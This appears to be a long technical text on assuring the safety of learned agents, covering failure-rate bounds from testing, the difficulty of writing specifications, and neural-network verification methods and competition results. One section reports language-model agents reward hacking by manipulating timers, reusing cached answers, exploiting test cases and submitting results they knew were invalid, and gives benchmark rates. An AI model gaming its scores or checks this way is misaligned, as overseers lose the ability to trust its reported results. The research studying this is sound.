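Suppose that each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be surprising. For a 95 per cent upper bound, find the value of p at which a clean record has only a 5 per cent chance:

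(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand clean runs therefore support an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent. If the true failure probability were higher than that, the tester would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. (This is different from saying that the agent has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound, which would require an assumption about how likely different values of p were to begin with.)

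For a system that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 3/T failures per hour after T hours without a failure. Demonstrating a target of one failure in 10⁹ hours therefore takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. One copy would take over a million years to accumulate that many hours, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years.

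Simulation is much faster. Ten thousand simulated cars, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would cover 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. The bound would apply to failures in the simulator. If the simulated brakes behave differently from real ones, as with the highway agents whose "brake" action only lowered a target speed, more runs won't correct the error.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the conditions of use. The emergency-braking network decides 20 times a second, or 72,000 times an hour, but successive images are nearly identical, so these are not 72,000 independent trials. A more reasonable trial is a whole drive, with starting conditions sampled from those the car will meet in service. The bound no longer applies if the traffic changes or if someone looks for inputs that cause a crash.

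All of this holds for programs too. Butler and Finelli were writing about conventional software, as was Littlewood, who concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Aviation combines tests with review, tracing and coverage rather than expecting developers to test for a billion hours. Hayhurst and colleagues attribute the reliance on coverage partly to the lack of objective test measures of software quality.

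None of this other evidence yields a numerical failure rate such as 10⁻⁹, but a code review can find a missing plan that would take millions of hours of testing to reveal. The proof for the written braking rule also covers every drive that satisfies its assumptions. A developer who loses these methods without replacing them has to rely on the 3/n bound. The loss matters much less for a target of one failure in a thousand runs, because 3,000 clean runs are enough.

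Strictly, any change to an agent resets the count of clean trials to zero, because the old trials tested a different agent. Butler and Finelli considered whether the record of past repairs could make up for this. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended this trend to their reliability target for a system that takes ten inputs a second, and found that reaching it would take 23 repairs. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

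That extrapolation also assumes that repairs keep improving the program. An engineer who makes a small change to readable code can argue from the code that most behaviour is unchanged and that the old tests of that behaviour still apply. A developer who retrains a network would need other evidence to show this.

### What researchers can read from a trained policy

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network functions from its internal values. One of their tools is a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from those values. If a probe could reliably predict "obstacle ahead" from a braking network's internal values, engineers would have something like one entry in a GWENDOLEN agent's list of beliefs.

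Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with. The researchers first used probes to look for concepts that a plan would need, then examined how plans formed inside the network. Finally, they altered the internal plans and found that the agent's behaviour changed.

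The last step is important because a probe can detect information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues also found that the learned procedure strongly resembles a parallel search from both ends of the problem. Other work of this kind on Sokoban includes *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which describes the mechanism of planning in a recurrent network (a network that carries information from step to step).

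This recovers part of what a code review would provide. An engineer who knows that an agent searches from both ends can think about where such a search might fail, and test those cases. However, a "strong resemblance" to an algorithm leaves room for exceptions, and a proof about the algorithm would not automatically hold for the network. Researchers also decide which concepts to probe for, so they could easily miss an unintended function that nobody suspected. And after retraining, they would have to check whether the description still fits. (Some researchers instead extract a readable program from the network and use that, which replaces the agent rather than explaining it.)

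### Large programs are hard to read too

Nobody reads the whole of a large program, so comparing networks with a three-line braking program may seem unfair. The evidence about a large program's code also has gaps. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every statement of well-written source code may exercise 75 per cent or less of the compiled machine code. Some programs also depend on large tables of numbers, which can be as hard to interpret as weights. DO-178C requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from such a table, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider practical only for simple tables of limited size.

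Tracing code to requirements lets reviewers divide the work. Each reviewer can check one requirement, the code that traces to it, and the tests for that code. A program ten times as long needs roughly ten times as many checks, which is a lot of work but possible. Splitting a network's weights among ten reviewers doesn't help, because no reviewer's share carries out an identifiable requirement.

A hand-programmed agent loses this advantage when hundreds of tuned constants affect every decision and nobody recorded what they were for. A small network could then be the safer choice, if a proof tool can check it over every input it might receive.

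## How can requirements be stated for behaviour that was learned?

An engineer who writes a braking program starts from a requirement such as "stop before the obstacle", divides it into smaller requirements, and writes plans that meet them. Someone who trains a network instead supplies examples or a reward to stand in for the requirement. The examples or reward may differ from the requirement, so a network can fit them well and still do the wrong thing.

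*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) separates the behaviour people intend, the behaviour they specify and the behaviour they implement, and describes how the three come to differ. Developers can specify the training data, the loss and the architecture, but these don't fully specify the resulting model. The paper also calls the lack of an explicit specification a virtue, because it makes networks suitable for problems that nobody can specify in detail.

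The usual objective for training on examples shows how much is missing. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

L(w) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λR(w)

where w stands for the weights, (xᵢ, yᵢ) is one of m examples with its correct output, ℓ is the penalty for the network's error on that example, and λR(w) is an extra penalty that favours simpler networks. Inputs outside the m examples appear nowhere in the formula. The first term is also an average, so ten errors among 10,000 images barely raise it, even if those ten are the only images of people in wheelchairs.

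### FrozenLake: one reward and two requirements

One version of FrozenLake is small enough to compare a reward with the requirements it replaced. The grid has nine tiles:

```
1 start    2          3 hole
4          5          6
7 hole     8          9 goal
```

As before, the agent may slide to either side of the direction it picks. If it runs into the edge of the grid, it stays where it is. For this version, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. They used the reward from the first section, which was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Reaching the goal ended the attempt.

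They then wrote down two requirements. The state is a list of nine numbers, with a 1 for the agent's tile and 0 for the others. "No hole" therefore means that the third and seventh numbers are below 0.1, and "goal" means that the ninth is above 0.9. If AXⁱ stands for "after i steps, on every possible run", the requirements are

safety: AX¹(no hole) ∧ AX²(no hole) ∧ … ∧ AXᵏ(no hole)

success: AX¹(no hole) ∧ … ∧ AXᵏ⁻¹(no hole) ∧ AXᵏ(goal)

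The researchers checked both for k from 1 to 10, using an exact method that a later section explains. They proved the safety requirement and refuted the success requirement.

The safety result is not trivial, since the reward has no term for holes. One policy that avoids them is:

```
down       left       hole
up         right      down
hole       right      goal
```

On tile 2, the agent heads left, back towards the start. It may slide down to tile 5, which is progress, but it can't slide right, into the hole. Heading directly away from the hole works on every tile next to one, because the agent never slides backwards.

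The network's failure to meet the success requirement is weaker evidence about the network than it seems, because no agent, neural or programmed, can guarantee to be on the goal at step k. On the start tile, each of the four directions can leave the agent against the edge, so it may still be on tile 1 after any number of steps. Writing the requirement down made it easy to discover that it was impossible to meet.

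The reward contained no deadline. If the three outcomes of each move are equally likely, the policy above takes 16.5 steps on average to reach the goal, and only 38 per cent of attempts reach it within ten. But the policy eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, so it earns the maximum average reward unless the trainer discounts late rewards or cuts long attempts short. Each training attempt also ended at the goal, so the agent was not trained to stay there. In the model that the researchers checked, the game continues after the agent reaches the goal, and an agent that arrives early can slide off again before step k.

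A more useful requirement would combine a deadline with a probability, such as reaching the goal within 50 steps in 95 per cent of attempts. Checking this requirement would need a stochastic model.

### Requirements over distances and speeds

These requirements were easy to write because the state is just a position on a grid. A car's distance and speed are nearly as convenient. Seshia and colleagues write the requirement for an emergency-braking system as

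G [moving ⇒ distance > Δ]

where G means "always" and Δ is the minimum safe distance to anything around the car.

If the network receives the gap and the speed directly, an engineer can also write a requirement for a single decision, in the form "if the input satisfies P, the output must satisfy Q". For the braking car, P could be that the gap is no larger than v²/(2b) + vT + L, and Q could be that braking gets the highest score. The engineer can copy P from the written rule even though no weight in the network corresponds to a stopping distance.

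Some requirements can be stated without knowing the right threshold. For example, a car that brakes at some gap should also brake at any smaller gap at the same speed. Seshia and colleagues call this property monotonicity, and illustrate it with loan applications, where a higher income shouldn't turn an approval into a refusal. The one-unit network from the first section satisfies the braking version, because its score for braking rises as the gap shrinks, but it still hits the obstacle at 30 metres per second. Checking partial requirements like this can reveal faults in a network, but passing them is only weak evidence that the network is good.

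### No formula for a pedestrian

A 752 by 480 camera image has 360,960 pixels. To state "brake for pedestrians" as a requirement on a network that receives such images, someone would need a condition on those pixels that is true when the image shows a pedestrian and false otherwise.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains why attempts to write a specification for pedestrian detection fail. An engineer can define a pedestrian in logic using other concepts, but a checker that receives an array of pixels needs those concepts defined too, and they are no easier to define. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) argues that writing a proper specification over the inputs is no easier than programming a solution to the task. Such a specification could itself be run as the detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

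A hand-written detector would have the same problem. The earlier proofs about programmed agents avoided it only because they stated requirements about beliefs such as *obstacle* and assumed the sensors were correct.

Researchers have tried to broaden what counts as a specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* suggests specification languages better suited to images, such as one that models an object as an arrangement of parts. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a second network to recognise, say, stop signs, and uses its answer as the definition of a stop sign. A proof can then establish that the network being verified responds correctly whenever the second network detects a sign. If the second network overlooks a faded sign, the proof doesn't cover that case.

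### Local robustness

Most research on proofs about networks has taken a different route and avoided the definition altogether. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), the field still centres on local robustness, largely because it remains well defined for images and text. Take a reference image x to which the network gives the label i. The network is ε-robust at x if, for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and every other label j,

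F(x′)[i] − F(x′)[j] > 0

Here F(x′)[i] is the network's score for label i, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, no combination of changes of up to 0.02 per value can change the label.

A network that labels every image "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust, so someone still has to check the labels of the reference images. The guarantee also covers only images that are almost identical to a reference. When a person in a black coat moves slightly in front of a white wall, some pixels at the edge of the coat go from white to black, a change of nearly 1. This is far outside the guarantee, although the scene looks the same to a driver.

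Geng and colleagues found that in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the regions around training images covered none of the test images. Larger regions would not help, because an image that fools the network can be closer to a training image than an ordinary new example of the same digit is.

One proposal is to take the specification from inside the network. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the method lists the units that are on, or off, for nearly all training images of each digit. It then proves that every input with that pattern receives the right label. The patterns cover up to 84 per cent of the test images. However, a pattern taken from the network can reproduce the network's mistakes. At the loosest setting, the pattern for 0 matched 967 of the 980 test images of a 0, but also 20 images of other digits.

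Seshia and colleagues would instead measure similarity between scenes, described by things like the positions of cars and people, and require similar outputs for images of similar scenes. This would handle the person in the black coat, but it needs a procedure for turning scene descriptions into images, and they say much work remains on all of these parts.

### Error rates, data and operating conditions

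*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows what developers can require when they want evidence about a whole product. SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator, must brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The developers translated this rule into measurable requirements.

Some of SMIRK's requirements are limits on error rates. Within 50 metres, the detector may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians. In 99 per cent of five-image sequences, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. False detections are also limited, because braking hard for no reason can also kill people. The developers took one threshold, 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres, from an example in the safety guidance they were following, then tested whether it was adequate for SMIRK.

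An overall error rate can be low even when a system performs badly for one group. SMIRK's data includes eight kinds of pedestrian, one of them a child. If all eight appear equally often, a detector could miss the child in 56 per cent of the child's images, never miss anyone else, and still meet the 7 per cent limit, although it would fail the rule about sequences. Setting a limit for each class solves this problem, but only for the classes that someone thought to list.

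Other requirements concern the data. The images must show upright pedestrians from every angle, at distances from 10 to 100 metres, sometimes partly hidden, and at any pace from standing still to running at 15 kilometres an hour. A reviewer can check the data against this list without understanding the network. The developers describe 616 simulated scenarios for each kind of pedestrian, with walking and running speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second. None has a pedestrian who stands still throughout, although the data requirements mention standing and SMIRK is supposed to brake for a stationary person. Even a complete data set would not show what the network learned from it.

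Finally, the developers defined an operating domain, the conditions in which the system has to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow. It covers a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The requirements exclude people who are sitting or lying on the road, so they don't protect someone who has fallen over. A narrow domain makes every other claim easier to support, but a real car would also have to detect when it had left the domain. SMIRK has a second trained model to reject images unlike its training data, but that model can also make mistakes.

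An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described a similar compromise. Teams have high-level metrics for things like safety and comfort, the engineer said, but these are "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification".

### Agents that exploit the score

In FrozenLake, the agent could earn the reward only by reaching the goal, so the missing deadline did little harm. In a richer environment, an agent may be able to earn a reward without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they use the term for both training rewards and test scores.

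*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes cases documented by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which language-model agents used cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their work. In the timer cases, the evaluators wanted a faster program, but the score was based on the timer's reading, and changing the timer was easier than speeding up the program. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the test cases in a preliminary evaluation.

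Reward hacking rates depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in synthetic machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Planted shortcuts are probably easier to find than natural ones, so the 57.1 per cent figure is not an estimate for ordinary work. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling rates from different set-ups.

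There is some evidence that training from reward makes the problem worse. On one test, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 per cent, while R1-Zero, a version of it tuned by reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9 per cent. This is only one pair of models, and *EvalSafetyGap* calls the comparison suggestive.

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as an exploit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, counts an attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose, for example if they edit the software that collects the measurements. Language models read every run, and people checked each counted finding by hand. The count excludes eleven borderline cases, including brief edits to a local build script.

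### Why a prompt is not a specification

An operator can tell a language-model agent in plain words not to cheat, but the prompt is another input to the network, and its effect depends on the weights, just as the effect of a camera image does. The instruction also does not determine which runs comply. A program can check from a recorded drive whether the car stayed 5 metres from every obstacle, but someone has to judge whether a transcript satisfies the instruction "solve this in the intended way", and two people may disagree.

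*BAITBENCH* tried prompts that drew the agents' attention to validity, but these reduced reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. Other prompts might do better, and the benchmark covers just three families of exploit. However, a verifier needs a statement to prove, and even a prompt that always worked would not provide one. The operator would have to write a condition on the agent's actions, such as that it must never change any file on a given list.

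### Is a requirement for the whole system enough?

Researchers disagree about how much the missing definition of "pedestrian" matters. Some consider it the main obstacle, because a proof guarantees only the statement it proves. Geng and colleagues call reliable specifications an unavoidable challenge. If people can specify only local robustness, faster verification tools will prove robustness in more cases but still not show that the car stops for pedestrians.

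Others would write a specification for the whole car but not for its detector. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) points out that "maintain a safe distance of 5 m from obstacles" is much simpler to define than human-level perception. Starting from the system also shows which errors matter. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian may not affect braking, but missing either could be fatal. The paper therefore calculates how a detector's error rates affect the probability that the whole system meets its requirement.

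*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the perception network with a map that gives the probability of each output in each state of the system, so a model checker such as PRISM can analyse the resulting model. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses system-level rules to train the perception model, and reports safer driving in a simulator.

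This approach works well when the network's inputs are distances and speeds, but part of the original problem returns when they are camera images. Seshia and colleagues favour specifying the whole system and deriving constraints on the network from that specification, but they concede that these constraints only guide the search for counterexamples and don't specify the network. The probabilities in the map also have to come from images whose correct labels are known. A simulator can label its images automatically, but a person usually has to label each image of a real road, using judgement in place of the missing formula.

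The answer can also depend on how the errors cluster. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 7 per cent of images, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second takes ten images a second. The car takes about 12 images as it approaches a person from 80 metres to 55 metres, where the written rule requires it to brake. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in all 12 is 0.07¹², or about 1 in 70 trillion. If the detector always misses the same 7 per cent of people, perhaps because of their clothing, the probability is 7 in 100. A map from states to outputs will give the first probability unless the state includes the clothing.

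## Can a single decision of a neural agent be proved safe?

A requirement on a single decision usually covers infinitely many inputs, so nobody can test them all. Verification tools instead search for a counterexample, an input covered by the requirement for which the network produces a forbidden output. An engineer can run any counterexample the tool finds through the network to confirm the failure. If the tool shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved that the network meets the requirement.

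A made-up network with two hidden units is enough to show how the tools work. It receives the distance d to an obstacle, in metres, and computes a braking score

y = ReLU(6 − d) − 3·ReLU(3 − d)

where ReLU(z) is max(0, z). The car brakes when y is above 0. Suppose the requirement is that it brakes at every distance from 0 to 5 metres, and a tester tries four of them:

| Distance d | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
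|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score y | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The car brakes in each of these cases. But at 1 metre the first term is 5 and the second is 6, so the score is −1 and the car drives on. Below 3 metres the score is 2d − 3, which is zero or less at 1.5 metres and under, so the network brakes for obstacles at a moderate distance but not for the closest ones.

The written rule "brake if d < 6" makes the same decision as the network at every distance above 1.5 metres. A reader can prove that the rule meets the requirement just by noticing that 5 is less than 6. To prove the same for the network, the reader has to work out how its two terms combine. One more test at 1 metre would have exposed the network's fault, but a network that receives an image has far too many possible inputs for a tester to rely on trying the right one.

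### Encoding the network exactly

The function max(0, z) has a bend at zero, so linear constraints alone can't describe it. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solves this by adding a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. Suppose z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Then x equals max(0, z) exactly when some choice of δ satisfies

x ≥ 0

x ≥ z

x ≤ uδ

x ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

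If δ is 1, the unit is on. The second and fourth constraints force x to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least zero. If δ is 0, the unit is off. The first and third constraints force x to be zero, and the second then requires z to be at most zero. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) describes an equivalent encoding with one extra variable, and notes that suitable values of l and u are guaranteed to exist only if the requirement limits every input.

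For distances from 0 to 5, the first unit of the braking network is always on, so it needs no δ. The second has z = 3 − d, which runs from −2 to 3. An engineer adds the constraint y ≤ 0 and asks a solver for a distance that satisfies all the constraints. With δ = 0, the distance is at least 3 and the score is 6 − d, which is never below 1. With δ = 1, the distance is at most 3 and the score is 2d − 3, so the solver can return d = 1 as a counterexample. If the engineer asks only about distances from 2 to 5, neither case has a solution, which proves that the car brakes throughout that range.

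The FrozenLake results came from this encoding, repeated for each step of the game. If the solver makes no numerical errors, the encoding never gives a false alarm or misses a counterexample. But every unit that could be either on or off needs its own δ, and each δ can double the number of cases.

### Propagating bounds

A cheaper method pushes a range of inputs through the network one layer at a time. For distances from 2 to 5:

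1. 6 − d lies between 1 and 4, so the first unit's output does too.
2. 3 − d lies between −2 and 1, so the second unit's output lies between 0 and 1.
3. The score is therefore at least 1 − 3 × 1 = −2 and at most 4 − 3 × 0 = 4.

The car brakes only if the score is positive, so a calculated range of −2 to 4 doesn't show whether it will always brake. The true range is 1 to 3. The calculation reached −2 by combining the first unit's output at 5 metres with the second unit's output at 2 metres, but the obstacle can't be at both distances at once. The result is an over-approximation, which contains every score the network can produce and some that it can't. An entirely positive range would therefore have proved that the car always brakes.

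Splitting the inputs makes the bounds tighter. From 3 to 5 metres the second unit is off, and the score lies between 1 and 3. From 2 to 3 metres, the same three steps give a range from 0 to 4, which just fails because the car doesn't brake at a score of 0. But both units are on throughout this piece, so a tool can combine the terms before it calculates any bounds:

(6 − d) − 3(3 − d) = 2d − 3

This lies between 1 and 3. The score is therefore at least 1 at every distance from 2 to 5. (A second cut at 2.5 metres would also have worked without any algebra, and gives a score of at least 0.5.)

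Researchers call this procedure branch and bound. The tool calculates bounds for a piece and discards the piece if the bounds prove the requirement. Otherwise it tests some actual inputs and stops if one fails. If none fails, it splits the piece and repeats. On the piece from 0 to 3 metres, it might try d = 0, find a score of −3, and stop.

A tool can split the inputs into smaller ranges, or it can split a unit into two cases, on and off. Halving the range of each of five inputs once gives 32 pieces, which is manageable. Doing the same for the 3,072 values in a small colour image gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so tools for image networks usually split units.

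Better bounds also reduce the need for splitting. Between 2 and 5 metres, the second unit's output falls from 1 to 0, and it never rises above the straight line (5 − d)/3 that joins those two values. Replacing the output with the line gives

y ≥ (6 − d) − 3 × (5 − d)/3 = 1

which proves the requirement without any split. This is linear bound propagation. It works perfectly here because the network is tiny. In a deeper network, each line leaves a gap between itself and the true output, and the gaps can grow from layer to layer. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, still lists loose bounds among the main problems for these methods.

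### How hard is the problem in general?

The number of on/off patterns can double with every unit, so *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to. In the paper's experiments, the method could ignore many of the units.

The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in every case. Part of what NP-complete means is that a "yes" answer to "does any allowed input produce a forbidden output?" can be checked quickly, given the right hint. Here the hint is a list of which units are on and which are off. With that list, the remaining constraints are linear, and computers can solve them quickly.

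Second, the problem is at least as hard as a large family of logic puzzles for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. A ReLU unit can do simple logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. By combining such pieces, someone can turn a puzzle about true and false statements into a network, so that finding a certain output means solving the puzzle. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all of these puzzles too, and most computer scientists doubt that this is possible.

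Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in Katz and colleagues' proof of NP-completeness. For example, the original proof used an input as the hint without showing that the input could be written in a reasonable number of digits. NP-completeness holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so restricting engineers to shallow networks would not remove the difficulty.

NP-completeness means that nobody can promise a verification tool will finish by a deadline, and a time-out is not evidence that the network is safe or unsafe. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem becomes tractable when the number of ReLU units is bounded. A unit that can't switch within the input set adds no cases to check. For distances from 3.5 to 4.5 metres, neither unit in the braking network switches, so the proof takes one line.

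Deciding whether a hand-written program with hundreds of interacting yes-or-no conditions can ever reach a bad action is, in the worst case, just as hard as deciding this for a neural network. An engineer can often avoid that case by writing a simple rule such as "brake if d < 6". Someone who trains a network has less control over how its units interact.

### What the tools can do

Researchers compare their tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. The organisers supply networks and requirements, and run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with time limits. An "instance" is one requirement to be checked on one network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools.

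The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The time limits averaged a little over two minutes per instance. The tool combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and also uses MILP for some smaller networks.

Its results varied a great deal between networks:

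| Task | Weights in each network | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | About 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

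The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every requirement on VGG-16 but failed on more than a third of those for transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. A small set of inputs around one image may leave most units of a large network fixed, whereas a transformer multiplies quantities together, which makes its outputs harder to bound.

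The 94 per cent figure depends partly on the choice of benchmarks. Nearly a third of the instances come from the sentence benchmark, whose networks are very small, and without them the share falls to 91 per cent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 46 per cent of all instances, so many of them were easy. But some of the image benchmarks were made harder, because their creators had removed the images that a simple method could already prove. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed at least seven of the 24 main-track benchmarks, and entrants may tune their tools. The share can't be compared directly with earlier years, because the benchmarks change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports only 16 in the main track.

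Tools have still improved substantially since *Reluplex*. Some of the original questions about a set of aircraft networks took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to prove safe. In one benchmark, six image classifiers had been trained this way, but the verification tool α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 5 per cent of 60,000 questions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The training also reduces accuracy. One network design classified 84 per cent of images correctly when trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, but only 57 per cent when trained to resist changes of up to 8/255. At the larger size, the tool could certify correct answers for only 35 per cent of the images.

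### Driving networks and language models

Some of the benchmarks resemble parts of a driving system, but their designers simplified them. The object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with most of its network replaced by a much smaller one, and it receives images of 52 by 52 pixels. The requirement is that at least one detection of the object remains after small changes to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 instances. The traffic-sign networks receive images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, and no tool proved any requirement about them.

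Another benchmark describes each input with five numbers instead of raw pixels, one for the distance to a vehicle and four for the surroundings. One network generates an image from these numbers, and a second estimates the distance from the image. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 instances, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. A proof covers only images that the first network can generate, not photographs of a real road, which may contain things that network never learned to generate.

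Language models, with their billions of weights, are much further from being verifiable. The vision transformers in the competition use the same basic design as language models, but they have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. They classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

The sentence benchmark shows what researchers can currently prove about text. It includes tasks such as recognising when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The proof covers only the small network, for inputs inside a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. The box may contain points that match no sentence, and it may leave out rewordings that nobody generated. The developers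 had trained the small networks to resist such changes, yet α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 61 per cent of the boxes.

A developer can realistically hope to prove a requirement about a small network that receives distances and speeds. For a camera network, the available proofs mostly cover small changes to particular images. There is no comparable proof that a language-model agent will choose a safe command for every message it might receive. These results all concern a single decision, and proofs about repeated decisions bring further difficulties.

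### When a "proved" result is false

The proofs so far assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round the results of calculations. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so near 100,000,000 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart.

Suppose a network calculates the braking score as before, then adds 100,000,000 and subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, so the proof that y is at least 1 from 2 to 5 metres still holds. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a score between 1 and 3 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, so the car doesn't brake in that range despite the proof. The example is exaggerated, but a much smaller error can change the decision when the score is close to zero. The result can also depend on the order of the additions, which may differ between two machines running the same network.

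A second danger is that the tool makes a calculation error. In the MILP encoding for distances from 0 to 5 metres, the correct upper bound u for the second unit is 3. If a bug made the tool use 1, the constraint x ≤ uδ would exclude every distance below 2 metres, where all the failures lie, and the solver would report that the network is safe. A rounding error would be much smaller, but it could exclude a counterexample in the same way.

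In VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, it is hard to catch a tool that wrongly reports "safe". The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept "safe" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT received full marks for reporting that all 200 requirements held, though no other tool could prove more than 123. ACT may have been right, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

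Even a counterexample can be disputed. Suppose the braking network is required to brake from 1.50001 to 5 metres. It meets this requirement, because its score at 1.50001 metres is 0.00002. In earlier competitions, the constraints had a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a requirement, another could refute it, and both would be counted as correct. In 2026 the organisers checked each input exactly and ran it through a fixed version of standard software. They still gave full points for an output that missed violating the requirement by up to 0.0001. A tool that submitted 1.50001 metres as a counterexample would therefore get full points, but its answer wouldn't count against a tool that had proved the requirement. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on such borderline cases still depends on how the software does its arithmetic.

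One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding can only loosen the bounds. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. A developer can also prove a larger margin than the decision needs. If the score is at least 1 in exact arithmetic, and a separate analysis shows that rounding changes it by at most 0.001, the computed score is at least 0.999 and the car still brakes.

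Some researchers want tools to produce a proof that a separate program can check. For the braking network, the proof could be:

- from 2 to 3 metres, both units are on and the score is 2d − 3, which is at least 1;
- from 3 to 5 metres, only the first unit is on and the score is 6 − d, which is at least 1;
- these two pieces cover the whole range.

A checker only has to confirm these statements, which it can do with exact fractions, without knowing how the tool found the split. The tool can therefore be large, heavily optimised or written by someone the reviewer doesn't trust, because a mistake in its search would produce a proof that fails the check. This may matter more as AI writes more of the software. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was written in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it in the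 main track, but a competition tests a tool on only some of the problems it could be given.

VNN-COMP already requires evidence for every counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs of safety as a longer-term goal. Proofs can be much larger than counterexamples, because a counterexample is one input, while a proof may need an entry for every piece the tool examined, and a hard instance can produce an enormous number of pieces. A checked proof about exact arithmetic also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network, so the developer still needs a margin like the one above, or a checker that models the actual arithmetic.

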